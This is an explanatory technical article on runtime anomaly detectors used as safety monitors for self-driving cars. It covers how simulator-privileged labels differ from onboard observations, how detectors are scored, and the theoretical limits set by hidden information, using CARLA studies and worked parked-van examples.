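# Runtime anomaly detection as a safety monitor for self-driving vehicles: onboard perception and privileged simulator labels

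## What the monitor sees and what the simulator knows

A runtime monitor for a self-driving vehicle is software that runs alongside the driving system and raises an alarm when that system may be failing or in danger. Many monitors are anomaly detectors, which engineers fit to data from normal driving and which give high scores to anything unlike it. On the road, a detector can use only sensor data, the vehicle's own motion and the outputs of the vehicle's software. Researchers mostly test detectors in a simulator, where a program computes the correct labels from an exact record of the simulated world. That record includes objects no camera could detect, such as a van behind a building. Whether good test results carry over to real streets depends on the gap between the information available to the detector and the information used to compute the labels.

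### The driving system and its monitor

Many driving systems divide the work among modules, and *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes the usual chain. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and positioning sensors feed a localization module, which estimates where the vehicle is, and a perception module, which detects and tracks nearby road users. A prediction module estimates where those road users will go, a planning module generates a path for the vehicle, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. End-to-end systems remove most of these divisions by using one neural network to map sensor data directly to driving actions or a future path.

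The survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a monitor as a component that runs in parallel with the perception network and reads its inputs, internal layers or outputs without changing the network. In a modular system, the monitor can also read the messages between modules. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats the fallback, the action an alarm triggers, as part of the monitor's design. In its example, emergency braking should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it a little for another moving vehicle.

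*Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) groups detectors by how they compute an anomaly score. Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild normal data and use the rebuilding error as the score, on the assumption that the network rebuilds unfamiliar things badly. Prediction methods forecast the next camera frame and measure how much the real frame differs from the forecast. Other methods use the driving network's uncertainty, or the distance between a new input and the training data. All of these methods measure some form of unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous.

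### Anomaly, hazard and failure

An anomaly is an input or behavior unlike what the detector's builders treated as normal, and it may be harmless. A hazard is a situation, common or unusual, that can lead to harm unless the vehicle responds. A failure is a defined bad outcome or error, such as a collision, a lane departure or a missed pedestrian.

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a harmless anomaly on a crowded residential street, where a small car is parked at right angles to the rest to fit a short gap. From a distance it looks like a car pulling out. A detector trained on data with only parallel parking might well raise an alarm.

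A highway cut-in is dangerous but ordinary. A car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead, and if the vehicle behind does not brake, they collide. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-in as one of their two test scenarios partly because it represents common highway driving. Breitenstein and colleagues, however, label a sudden lane change without a signal "anomalous", their term for dangerous situations that the training data did not contain. Both choices are defensible, because whether such an event is anomalous depends on what driving data the builders collected. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) note in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that an earlier classification lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the BMW and Daimler systems that drive themselves with a human on standby operate only in traffic jams.

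A perception network can fail when nothing about the scene is anomalous. For example, it can miss a pedestrian stepping onto a marked crossing in plain view on a clear afternoon. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows how loosely anomalies and errors are related, using small everyday photographs instead of driving scenes. The image classifier got 93.7% of the unaltered test pictures right, and 80.4% when their brightness was doubled. A perfect detector of brightened pictures would therefore have rejected about four correct answers for every wrong one. It would also have accepted every mistake on the unaltered pictures, about one picture in sixteen.

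Hazards and failures also don't always occur together. A vehicle that brakes smoothly when another vehicle cuts in has met a hazard without failing. If its software overlooks a parked car on the far side of the street, that is a failure, even though the parked car poses no hazard.

Both people and machines easily confuse oddity with danger. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) assembled 610 images, not chosen specifically for driving, and labeled each separately for oddity and danger. They then asked six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to do the same. With step-by-step prompts, the models flagged 96 to 99% of the hazardous images. But 27 to 40% of the images they flagged as hazardous were not, and the researchers found that the models often mistook oddity for danger.

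Papers also differ in how they use "anomaly" and "hazard." Bogdoll and colleagues use "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a deviation as an anomaly only if it leads to a hazard or a system failure. It takes its labels from simulated crashes and road departures, so a detector that scores well on them is a failure predictor. ISO 21448, the international standard for dangers that arise without any broken part, defines "hazard" more narrowly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarizes the definition as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's own hazardous behavior. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that does not slow properly, which becomes a hazardous event once a pedestrian is near. On that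 reading, the hazard is the vehicle's failure to brake for the cut-in, and the cut-in is the setting.

### What a simulator stores

CARLA is a widely used open-source driving simulator. A server runs the simulated town, and a separate program drives a car through it by sending commands and receiving sensor readings. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (*CARLA*, 2017) designed the simulator to provide much more than a real car's sensors would. It supplies the exact location and bounding box (enclosing box) of every moving object, the true distance and object class at each camera pixel, the state of the traffic lights, and data on collisions and traffic violations. The project's current website, for CARLA 1.0, advertises such ground truth for every frame and calls part of it "privileged information".

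Most of the simulator's records don't depend on whether the vehicle can see the object. The sample script in CARLA's *Bounding boxes* tutorial draws a box around every vehicle within 50 meters and in front of the camera, without checking whether a wall blocks the view. In *Improve Bounding Box in Carla Simulator*, Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2024) give the name "ghost boxes" to the resulting outlines around cars parked or driving behind buildings. To remove them, they compared each box with the simulator's pixel-by-pixel class map and kept an ordinary-sized box only if at least 10% of its pixels belonged to the right kind of object. Ghost boxes are a nuisance when training an object detector, but when scoring a safety monitor they also show that the simulator records things the vehicle cannot detect.

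The simulated sensors provide much less information. By default, CARLA's lidar model discards 45% of its points at random to imitate the losses of a real device, while the list of bounding boxes stays exact.

CARLA's *Sensors reference* also describes a collision detector, which logs the time of each impact and what the car hit. A script can use that log to label every frame of a drive without human review. Simulation is also safer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that some scenes, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage with a real car. Equally important, simulation can produce crashes at a rate no road-testing program could match. Cheng and colleagues ran 12 hours of simulation for each of their two scenarios, and in the test portion alone, 25 of 75 highway drives and 99 of 132 intersection drives ended in a collision. CARLA can also replay a recorded drive exactly,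 so researchers can compare different sensors on the same events.

### Notation

Four symbols can describe nearly every experiment of this kind. The onboard observations *o* include sensor data, the vehicle's own motion and its software's outputs up to time *t*. The privileged state *s* is the exact information available to the simulator but not to the vehicle. A script uses *s* to compute the label *y*, which is either normal or anomalous, or safe or hazardous. The detector computes a score *a*(*o*), and the monitor raises an alarm when that score passes a threshold.

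Often *y* concerns the next few seconds and not the present instant. Cheng and colleagues label a frame unsafe if a collision follows within a horizon *H* of 3 seconds. If *T* is the time of the first collision in the drive, then

*y*(*t*) = 1 if 0 < *T* − *t* ≤ *H*, and *y*(*t*) = 0 otherwise.

The label at time *t* thus depends on states that have not happened yet, and the detector has to anticipate them from *o*. (Cheng and colleagues use different letters: *O* for the simulator's record and *M* for the onboard messages.)

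### Three places where privileged state can enter

Privileged state can enter an experiment through the label, the training or the detector's inputs at test time.

When the simulator information *s* is used only for labels, researchers build the detector from onboard data, run it, and then use *s* to check whether its alarms were right. A reconstruction detector that learns only from normal driving can work this way. SelfOracle, which uses sensor observations, is an early example.

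Privileged information from the simulator affects the detector when the labels are used to train it. Cheng and colleagues train their monitor to output a high score on frames where *y* = 1, and they use the labels again to set the alarm threshold. The monitor reads messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules over five consecutive frames, or a quarter of a second of driving. Its inputs do not include *s*, and Cheng and colleagues state that the monitor has no access to *s* during prediction.

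A detector that reads the privileged simulator state *s* directly at test time, and so computes *a*(*o*, *s*), is an oracle monitor. It could not run on a real vehicle, but it can serve as a reference because it shows what a monitor could do with perfect information.

A detector that requires *s* at every step can't be deployed on a public road, where *s* is unavailable. Using *s* for labeling and training doesn't prevent deployment, because both are finished before the vehicle sets off and computing *a*(*o*) then requires only onboard data.

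A monitor can easily be given privileged simulator data by accident. CARLA lists a lane-invasion detector and an obstacle detector among its sensors, alongside the camera and lidar models. According to the *Sensors reference*, the lane-invasion detector uses the simulator's road description, and the obstacle detector sweeps an invisible capsule ahead of the car and returns the identity and distance of whatever it touches. A real car has neither device, so a monitor that takes their readings as input is partly an oracle. The driving system can also pass privileged data to the monitor. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier studies of driving systems skipped perception and fed the simulator's true object positions straight to the planner. A monitor that read the "perception" messages of such a system would be reading *s*. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the full perception module of Apollo,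 Baidu's open-source driving system, on simulated sensor data, so its mistakes reached their monitor as they would on a road.

### How researchers score a detector

The table below shows how many frames from the highway test drives did and did not trigger an alarm from Cheng and colleagues' monitor at one threshold. The frame totals are theirs. The numbers with and without an alarm were calculated from their published percentages and are accurate to within about ten frames.

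| | Collision within 3 s | No collision within 3 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 607 | 2,190 | 2,797 |
| No alarm | 635 | 29,114 | 29,749 |
| Total | 1,242 | 31,304 | 32,546 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, 1,242 of 32,546, or 3.8%. Recall is the share of positive cases that set off the alarm, 607 of 1,242, or 48.9%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 607 of 2,797, or 21.7%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that set off the alarm, 2,190 of 31,304, or about 7.0%. Cheng and colleagues fixed the threshold on a separate set of drives, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, but the rate was higher on the test set.

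All of these except the base rate change with the threshold. Two other measures cover every threshold at once. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision comes from lowering the threshold step by step and averaging the precision at each step, weighted by how much the recall rose:

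AP = Σ (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) *P*ₖ,

where *R*ₖ and *P*ₖ are the recall and precision at step *k*. It approximates the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is the figure Cheng and colleagues report. A detector that scores at random gets an average precision about equal to the base rate.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. The monitor's AUROC of 0.774 on the highway drives looks respectable, but its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was only 0.219. That AUPRC is nearly six times the chance level, but it also reflects how many false alarms accompany each true one when unsafe frames are rare. At the intersection, where 15.3% of frames were unsafe, the AUROC was 0.918 and the AUPRC was 0.718. Part of the increase in AUPRC comes from the higher proportion of unsafe frames, so AUPRC is a poor basis for comparing detectors across data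 sets.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a reconstruction detector, trained only on collision-free frames, on the same onboard messages. On the highway its AUROC was 0.579, not far above chance. Their own monitor was trained with collision labels, but its network also differs in design from the detector's, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in performance comes from the labels.

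A monitor's measured recall can depend on whether it is scored on whole drives or single frames. Cheng and colleagues did both. In the per-drive scoring, they counted a collision as detected if the monitor raised an alarm on any frame of the drive. A rule-based monitor called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety detected 3 of the 25 highway collisions this way, but its per-frame recall was zero because none of its alarms in those drives came within the three seconds before impact.

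## How hidden information limits any onboard detector

Cheng and colleagues' monitor raised no alarm on about half of the highway frames that came just before a collision. Better training might have fixed this, or the onboard messages may have held no sign of the coming crash, in which case no monitor relying on them could have caught those frames. Probability theory gives an upper limit on the score of any detector that uses only the onboard observations *o*, which makes it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

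### The best possible onboard score

Suppose two moments in a simulated drive produce exactly the same onboard observations *o*, but in one a child is standing behind a parked van and in the other nobody is there. A detector computes its score from *o*, so it gives both moments the same score. Training can't change this, because the function *a* still receives only *o* however it is trained.

The best a detector can do is to score each observation by how often it goes with danger:

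*p*(*o*) = P(*y* = 1 | *o*),

the probability that the label is positive given everything the vehicle has observed. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that no other score computed from the same observations has a higher ROC curve at any point. (The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls.)

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. Among all alarm rules with a given false-positive rate, the rule with the highest recall raises its alarms where the ratio P(*o* | *y* = 1) / P(*o* | *y* = 0) is largest. Raising an alarm on any kind of observation adds some correct alarms and some false ones, and the best rule starts with the observations that add the most correct alarms per false one. Since *p*(*o*) increases with that ratio, ranking by *p*(*o*) gives the same order.

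Training with privileged state doesn't raise this limit. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) compare an oracle that has the privileged information at prediction time with a model that doesn't. One way to get a usable model from the oracle is to average its output over the hidden states that are possible given the observations. For the best possible oracle, that average is exactly *p*(*o*). Privileged training might still help a detector get closer to *p*(*o*) from limited data, but in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) argue that there is little theoretical basis for saying when it should.

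### The parked van

Suppose a test set has 10,000 short clips, 100 of which contain a hazard. In 60 of those, a pedestrian is in plain view; in the other 40, the pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van. Another 2,000 clips show an identical van with nobody behind it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the detector never misses a visible pedestrian or falsely detects one.

| What the vehicle observes | Hazardous clips | Safe clips | *p*(*o*) |
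|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in view | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Parked van, nobody in view | 40 | 2,000 | 0.0196 |
| Neither | 0 | 7,900 | 0 |

An oracle monitor reads the pedestrians' positions from the simulator and finds all 100 hazards without a false alarm. The best onboard detector has two useful settings. With a threshold above 0.0196, it finds the 60 visible pedestrians and raises no false alarms. With a lower threshold, it also raises an alarm at every van, so it finds all 100 hazards but raises 2,000 false alarms on 9,900 safe clips, a false-positive rate of 20.2%. Only 100 of its 2,100 alarms (4.8%) are correct. Raising an alarm at a random half of the vans would catch about 20 hidden pedestrians and raise about 1,000 false alarms, the same ratio of 50 false alarms per hidden pedestrian as raising an alarm at every van.

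To get the AUROC, pick one hazardous clip and one safe clip at random, and count a tie as half. A visible pedestrian outscores every safe clip. A hidden one outscores the 7,900 clips with no van and ties with the 2,000 that have one:

AUROC = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (7,900 / 9,900 + ½ × 2,000 / 9,900) ≈ 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.899 ≈ 0.96.

This detector cannot tell 40% of the hazards from an ordinary parked van, but its AUROC is still 0.96 because most of the safe clips are easy to classify. Adding 90,000 clips of empty road would raise the AUROC to 0.996, and the detector would still miss the same pedestrians. Average precision is much lower, at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.048 ≈ 0.62, and the extra clips would not change it. Recall at a false-positive rate that passengers would tolerate, measured separately for visible and hidden hazards, is more informative still.

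No onboard detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.96 on these clips, so a developer who treats the missing 0.04 as a defect could waste months trying to fix it. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) presents a way to estimate this ceiling from soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Averaging several yes-or-no labels for the same case gives an approximate soft label. In a simulator, researchers could get those yes-or-no labels by holding the onboard view fixed, resampling the hidden information and rerunning the labeling script each time. But the estimate is less certain when hazards are rare. For the same number of cases, the method's error bound is about 25 times as wide at a base rate of 1% as at 50%.

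### What privileged state is worth

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squared error also takes their size into account, and it gives an exact value for the missing information. Let

*q*(*o*, *s*) = P(*y* = 1 | *o*, *s*)

be the probability of a positive label given both the observations and the privileged state, and let *a* be any onboard score between 0 and 1. The detector's error is then a sum of three pieces:

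*y* − *a* = (*y* − *q*) + (*q* − *p*) + (*p* − *a*).

Now square both sides and average over all cases. The cross products average to zero, because *y* − *q* averages to zero for any fixed *o* and *s*, and *q* − *p* averages to zero for any fixed *o*. With E standing for the average, what remains is

E[(*y* − *a*)²] = E[(*p* − *a*)²] + E[(*q* − *p*)²] + E[*q*(1 − *q*)].

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives this as a special case of a rule that covers many other error measures. E[(*p* − *a*)²] is the detector's shortfall from the best onboard score, and better training can shrink it to zero. E[(*q* − *p*)²] is the value of privileged state, which is how much an ideal detector's squared error would fall if it could read *s*. E[*q*(1 − *q*)] is the uncertainty that remains even with *s*.

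*The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that extra information, such as the simulator's privileged state, always improves an ideal forecast unless the forecast would be the same without it. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) calls this kind of difference in forecast quality "grouping loss". The name fits the van clips well, because the detector has to put 2,040 of them in one group, while the simulator can sort them into two.

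In the example, *q* is 1 when a pedestrian is present and 0 otherwise, so only the van clips contribute:

[40 × (1 − 0.0196)² + 2,000 × (0.0196)²] / 10,000 ≈ 0.0039.

The number is small because hazards are rare. A forecast that always gave the base rate of 1% would have a squared error of 0.0099. Onboard observations can remove about 60% of that error, but removing the rest requires privileged state.

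The uncertainty term is zero here because the label depends only on where people are now, but it can be above zero for labels about the next few seconds. Suppose that 80 of the van clips had a person behind the van, and that in 40 of them the person stepped out within three seconds. A monitor with every present position and speed would detect all 80 people but might be unable to predict which 40 would step out. For those clips *q* is 0.5, and the uncertainty term is 80 × 0.25 / 10,000 = 0.0020. That is about half of the best onboard detector's error, so privileged state reduces error by only half as much as before. Even an oracle monitor can therefore score below a perfect 1, so it is fairer to compare an onboard detector with the oracle's actual score.

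Simulated people can be more predictable than real ones. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) scripted a pedestrian to start walking only when doing so would lead to a collision. A monitor with access to the script as well as the positions could predict when the pedestrian would start walking, but real pedestrians have no such script for it to read.

Sensors limit what a vehicle can do as well as what it can detect. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) measures how much task-relevant information a sensor provides and uses this to derive an upper bound on the performance of any robot that relies on that sensor. Its examples include avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) derives a tighter bound by accounting for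 the narrow range of states in which a good controller keeps the system. On a simple problem with a known answer and moderate sensor noise, its lower bound on cost was more than 80% of the true minimum. A better fallback cannot avoid such limits, because the software that chooses it uses the same sensors.

### Clues from context

Experienced drivers slow down beside a van parked outside a school, even when they can't see anyone behind it. A detector can learn to raise an alarm in the same situation, and the benefit can be large. Suppose that 400 of the 2,040 van clips were filmed near a school and that these contain 30 of the 40 hidden pedestrians. The probability of a hidden pedestrian is then 7.5% near a school and 0.6% elsewhere. A detector that raises an alarm at visible pedestrians and at vans near schools finds 90 of the 100 hazards with 370 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 3.7%.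 The AUROC rises to 0.98.

But the detector still can't see behind the van. Of the 400 vans near schools, 370 have nobody behind them and look the same as the other 30. The value of privileged state barely changes, from 0.0039 to 0.0038. Context has changed *p*(*o*), which by definition already accounts for everything the vehicle can observe, including the school.

A crash in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026 shows the difference. A Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the vehicle detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model estimates that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, though Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) cautions that the comparison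 with human drivers is "not that simple". Waymo's estimate is about reactions once the child was visible. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is also investigating whether the robotaxi approached with appropriate caution given its surroundings. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation five days after the crash, notes the drop-off hour, the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Those clues could have justified a lower speed, even though none of them could have revealed this particular child.

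Other drivers' behavior can be a much stronger clue than a school, because the hidden pedestrian may cause it. *People as Sensors* (2017) uses the actions of a driver with a better view to infer whether someone is crossing out of sight. If that driver brakes hard, the probability of a pedestrian can rise sharply. Still, several hidden scenes can fit the same behavior. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) points out that a driver may brake for one pedestrian or for a group, and that a car moving at a steady speed may have traffic ahead of it or an open road.

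A planner can act on the probability that someone is hidden without knowing whether anyone is there. In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict risk in areas blocked from view, using the road map and the vehicle's field of view. Their planner penalizes each path by that risk times the square of the vehicle's speed, so the vehicle slows down where someone might emerge.

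Jia and colleagues train such a network on invented hidden vehicles that they deliberately steer toward near-collisions, so the risk it predicts is not a real-world frequency. Nor is *p*(*o*) in any simulated test, because it depends on how often the scenario designers put somebody behind a van. If they did so half the time, the best detector in simulation would assign every parked van a 50% chance of hiding someone. On a street like the one in the example, 98% of its alarms at vans would be false.

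### Perception error models

Simulating realistic sensor data takes a lot of computing. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed a shortcut, which is to skip the sensors and model the mistakes. A perception error model takes the simulator's list of objects and returns the list that the vehicle's software might have produced:

perceived state = true state + error.

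A model of perception error has to depend on the scene, because a lidar detector may be excellent on nearby traffic and terrible on distant or partly blocked vehicles. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) reject the common assumption of fixed random noise for this reason in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*. Errors also take different forms, and *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded constant bias.

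Piazzoni and colleagues fitted their models to real recordings by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and comparing its output with the annotations. They divided the area around the car into cells 10 meters deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility for each. For every combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated how likely the software was to keep detecting an object it had already detected, how likely it was to detect one it had missed, and how large its position errors were.

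The researchers then put the models into a simulator and ran each test 500 times. The car came within a meter of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the model of camera-only perception, and in none with the models of lidar alone or of all the sensors together. The camera-only model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, and the driving software didn't recognize the coming collision. A monitor that checked only whether perception had found the pedestrian would have missed the problem.

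These models are useful for research on monitors because they supply both the true state and a plausible onboard version of it. They can also leak privileged information. The lowest visibility level in nuScenes runs from 0 to 40%, so a simulated pedestrian completely hidden by a van would get the same chance of detection as one who is one-third visible. Unless the simulator removes hidden objects first, the car will sometimes detect people it could not have seen. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes this step, filtering the true object list by field of view and visibility in addition to modeling sensor error.

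### Four sources of the gap

Uncertainty about the future can explain part of why an onboard detector scores below an oracle monitor or below a perfect 1. The rest of the shortfall can come from four sources: information the sensors don't capture, information they capture but perception loses, a score that measures novelty when the label measures danger, and errors in the label. Experiments that provide or withhold simulator state can measure parts of this gap.

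A model cannot recover information that never reached the vehicle, but what reaches it depends on the sensors, and some can detect a pedestrian the camera cannot see. In *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) used radar echoes off parked cars to locate people standing between the cars. In the simplest test, the system found a pedestrian 1.4 seconds before any part of the person appeared in the front camera. A car at 17 mph covers about 11 meters in that time. With a second pedestrian in the scene, the lead fell to between 0.5 and 1 second. The tests covered only three scenarios at a purpose-built site with two parked cars, so they show that the method can work but not that it is reliable in traffic. In the van example, a radar like this would separate some of the 40 dangerous vans from the 2,000 harmless ones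 and so raise the ceiling on the detector's performance.

Perception software can also discard information that the sensors did capture. Suppose a monitor reads only the software's messages *m*, which the software computes from raw sensor data *r*. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's rule then splits the value of privileged state to that monitor in two:

E[(P(*y* = 1 | *r*, *s*) − P(*y* = 1 | *r*))²] + E[(P(*y* = 1 | *r*) − P(*y* = 1 | *m*))²].

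The first average measures what the sensors never captured, and the second measures what perception lost. Better perception models can reduce that loss, and so can a monitor that reads the raw data. Perception error models cannot measure the two averages separately, because they treat the sensors and the software as one unit. For example, the camera-only car's position errors may come partly from the software and partly from relying on a single camera, which doesn't measure distance directly.

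A novelty score can fail even when the vehicle has all the information it needs, because rarity doesn't depend on the label. Suppose that 30 of the safe clips in the example showed a horse-drawn carriage. A detector that ranked clips only by rarity would put all 30 carriages above the 60 visible pedestrians. Converting the scores into probabilities would not help, since Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that any conversion that preserves their order leaves the ROC curve unchanged, apart from ties. Training on danger labels can fix the order if the labels are correct.

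Errors in the label lower the measured score of every detector that does better than chance, including the oracle. Suppose a share α of the clips marked hazardous are really safe, a share β of those marked safe are really hazardous, and the mistakes are random within each group. A formula in *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) then gives

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β) / 2.

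If one in ten hazard labels were wrong and every safe label were right, a perfect oracle monitor would score 0.95 and the best onboard detector in the van example would score 0.91. Correcting this requires better labeling, not a better detector. The formula doesn't cover systematic mistakes, such as a script that marks every close pass as a hazard. A detector trained on those labels would learn the mistake and score higher for repeating it. A smaller gap also doesn't always mean a better detector. If the labeling rule leaves out invisible objects, the gap shrinks because the 40 hidden pedestrians are no longer scored, even though they are still on the street.

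## How ground-truth labels are made from simulator state

If a labeling script left out the 40 hidden pedestrians in the van example, the best onboard detector's recall would rise from 60% to 100% at the threshold that gives no false alarms. Labeling scripts differ in many ways like this, including which variables they read.

### Collisions and road departures

The simplest labels come from the simulator's collision log. For each impact, CARLA also records the impulse, which measures how hard the two objects hit each other. The collision detector can produce a new event on every frame of contact, so a car scraping along a wall may generate many events. The labeling script has to merge these into one crash and use the time of the earliest one as the collision time *T*. To label a road departure, the script compares the car's exact position with the lane boundaries in the simulator's map.

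These labels are seldom wrong, but they cover only harm that occurred. If a child runs out and the car brakes in time, the collision log stays empty, and a monitor's warning about the child is counted as a false alarm. The labels also depend on the driving system, since some of the positive cases would disappear if a better system drove in the same traffic.

### Masks, boxes and voxels

A script labels where an anomaly is by reading the simulator's record of which object each camera pixel and lidar point belongs to. In *AnoVox*, Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) added 178 different strange objects to CARLA's towns, including household furniture and an ape, and used this record to label them automatically for both sensors.

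Camera detectors score each pixel, while lidar detectors score each point. To compare them, the researchers divided the space around the car into voxels, cubes half a meter on a side. The grid measures 100 by 100 by 64 meters and has about 5 million voxels. A voxel counts as anomalous if the visible point nearest its center belongs to an anomaly. Each voxel holds only one class, so a small object can be missing from the labels if a point on the road is nearer the center.

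Placing a camera detector's scores in this grid requires the distance to the object shown at each pixel, which an ordinary camera doesn't measure. Bogdoll and colleagues used exact distances from the simulator because a network that estimated them from the images did not place the scores accurately enough. Privileged state therefore affected the camera detector's result, even though it was not an input to the detector.

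Whether an anomaly is visible also depends on the sensor. In AnoVox's scenes with strange objects, an anomaly is visible in 14.8% of camera frames but in 74.8% of lidar frames. CarlAnomaly, another CARLA dataset, has separate labels for each sensor and, according to its *Sensor Setup*, a combined label that marks a moment as anomalous if any sensor picks up an anomaly. A detector that used only the front camera would lose points under the combined label for missing objects behind the car.

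A mask identifies a strange object but doesn't show whether it is dangerous. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that most anomalies in StreetHazards, an earlier CARLA dataset, lie where they don't matter for driving. AnoVox's automatic scenarios place them near the middle of the lane, where a car would hit them. The test set excludes scenarios in which a pedestrian was hit, because those collisions would have been unlabeled anomalies. It therefore tests whether a detector notices strange objects, such as an ape on the road, but not whether it notices pedestrian accidents.

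### Time to collision

A time-to-collision label can mark a near miss as well as a crash. The script reads the positions, sizes and speeds of two road users and computes

TTC = gap / closing speed.

A car 20 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. The script marks the frame hazardous if the TTC is below a threshold.

The threshold matters a great deal. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses 1.2 seconds. *Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections Use Case of Digital Twin* (2026) tested values from 0.1 to 1.2 seconds in a warning system with 232 virtual pedestrians. The best value, 1.1 seconds, gave a true-positive rate of 95.8% but a false-positive rate of 40%.

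The formula's main weakness is that TTC has no finite value unless the gap is shrinking, and no threshold fixes this. A car three meters behind another at highway speed counts as safe by this measure as long as their speeds match. In recorded traffic, *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) found that the following car was no faster than the one ahead in 51.2% of 745,540 car-following frames. The paper also modeled whether the cars would collide under an assumed closing acceleration. Among frames with a TTC of at least 1.25 seconds, 14.4% led to a modeled collision, and raising the cutoff to 4 seconds lowered that only to 13.6%. These percentages depend on the assumed acceleration, but they show how little a more cautious threshold can help.

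*NSF-HRPT* (2026) instead defines its ground-truth "time to collision" (TTC) as the time until the actual collision, which a script can compute only after the drive has ended. A near miss has a low TTC by the formula but no collision follows, so the two definitions give it opposite labels.

More elaborate scripts forecast paths. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) projects the car's motion forward and checks whether its bounding box would overlap that of any vehicle or pedestrian. It also flags any pedestrian within 10 meters, which could include someone waiting on the sidewalk. Reachability analysis goes further by covering every position that other road users could reach.

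Labels derived by any formula are worth checking against the collision log. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation* rates one scenario with a collision as low risk, partly because the minimum distance was 30 meters and the minimum TTC was 4.26 seconds. Colliding objects have a minimum distance of zero, so either the log is wrong, the measurements stopped before the collision, or they refer to something else.

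### Scripted behavior

When researchers script an anomaly, they can take its label from the script. In *A Simulation-Based Benchmark for Behavioral Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Shah, Lepird and colleagues (2021) generated normal and anomalous scenarios with Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes and how road users behave in them. They ran the scenarios in CARLA and defined four classes of road anomaly. Some anomalies, such as an overturned truck, are recognizable from a single image, while others have to be inferred from behavior, as when cars swerve to avoid broken glass.

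The privileged variable here is the script's record of which scenario is running and what each road user is doing. Shah and colleagues designed the benchmark for both sensor-based detectors and "semantic" detectors, which use a description of the scene. If that description comes directly from the simulator, a semantic detector is an oracle monitor, so its score isn't comparable with a sensor-based detector's.

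A script records what its author meant to happen, which may differ from what happened. *SDAC*, by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, includes a scenario in which a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked bus. The danger depends on the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the distance to the bus, and how close the car is when the pedestrian starts walking. The researchers searched for dangerous combinations of these values, but with other values the same script would produce an uneventful crossing.

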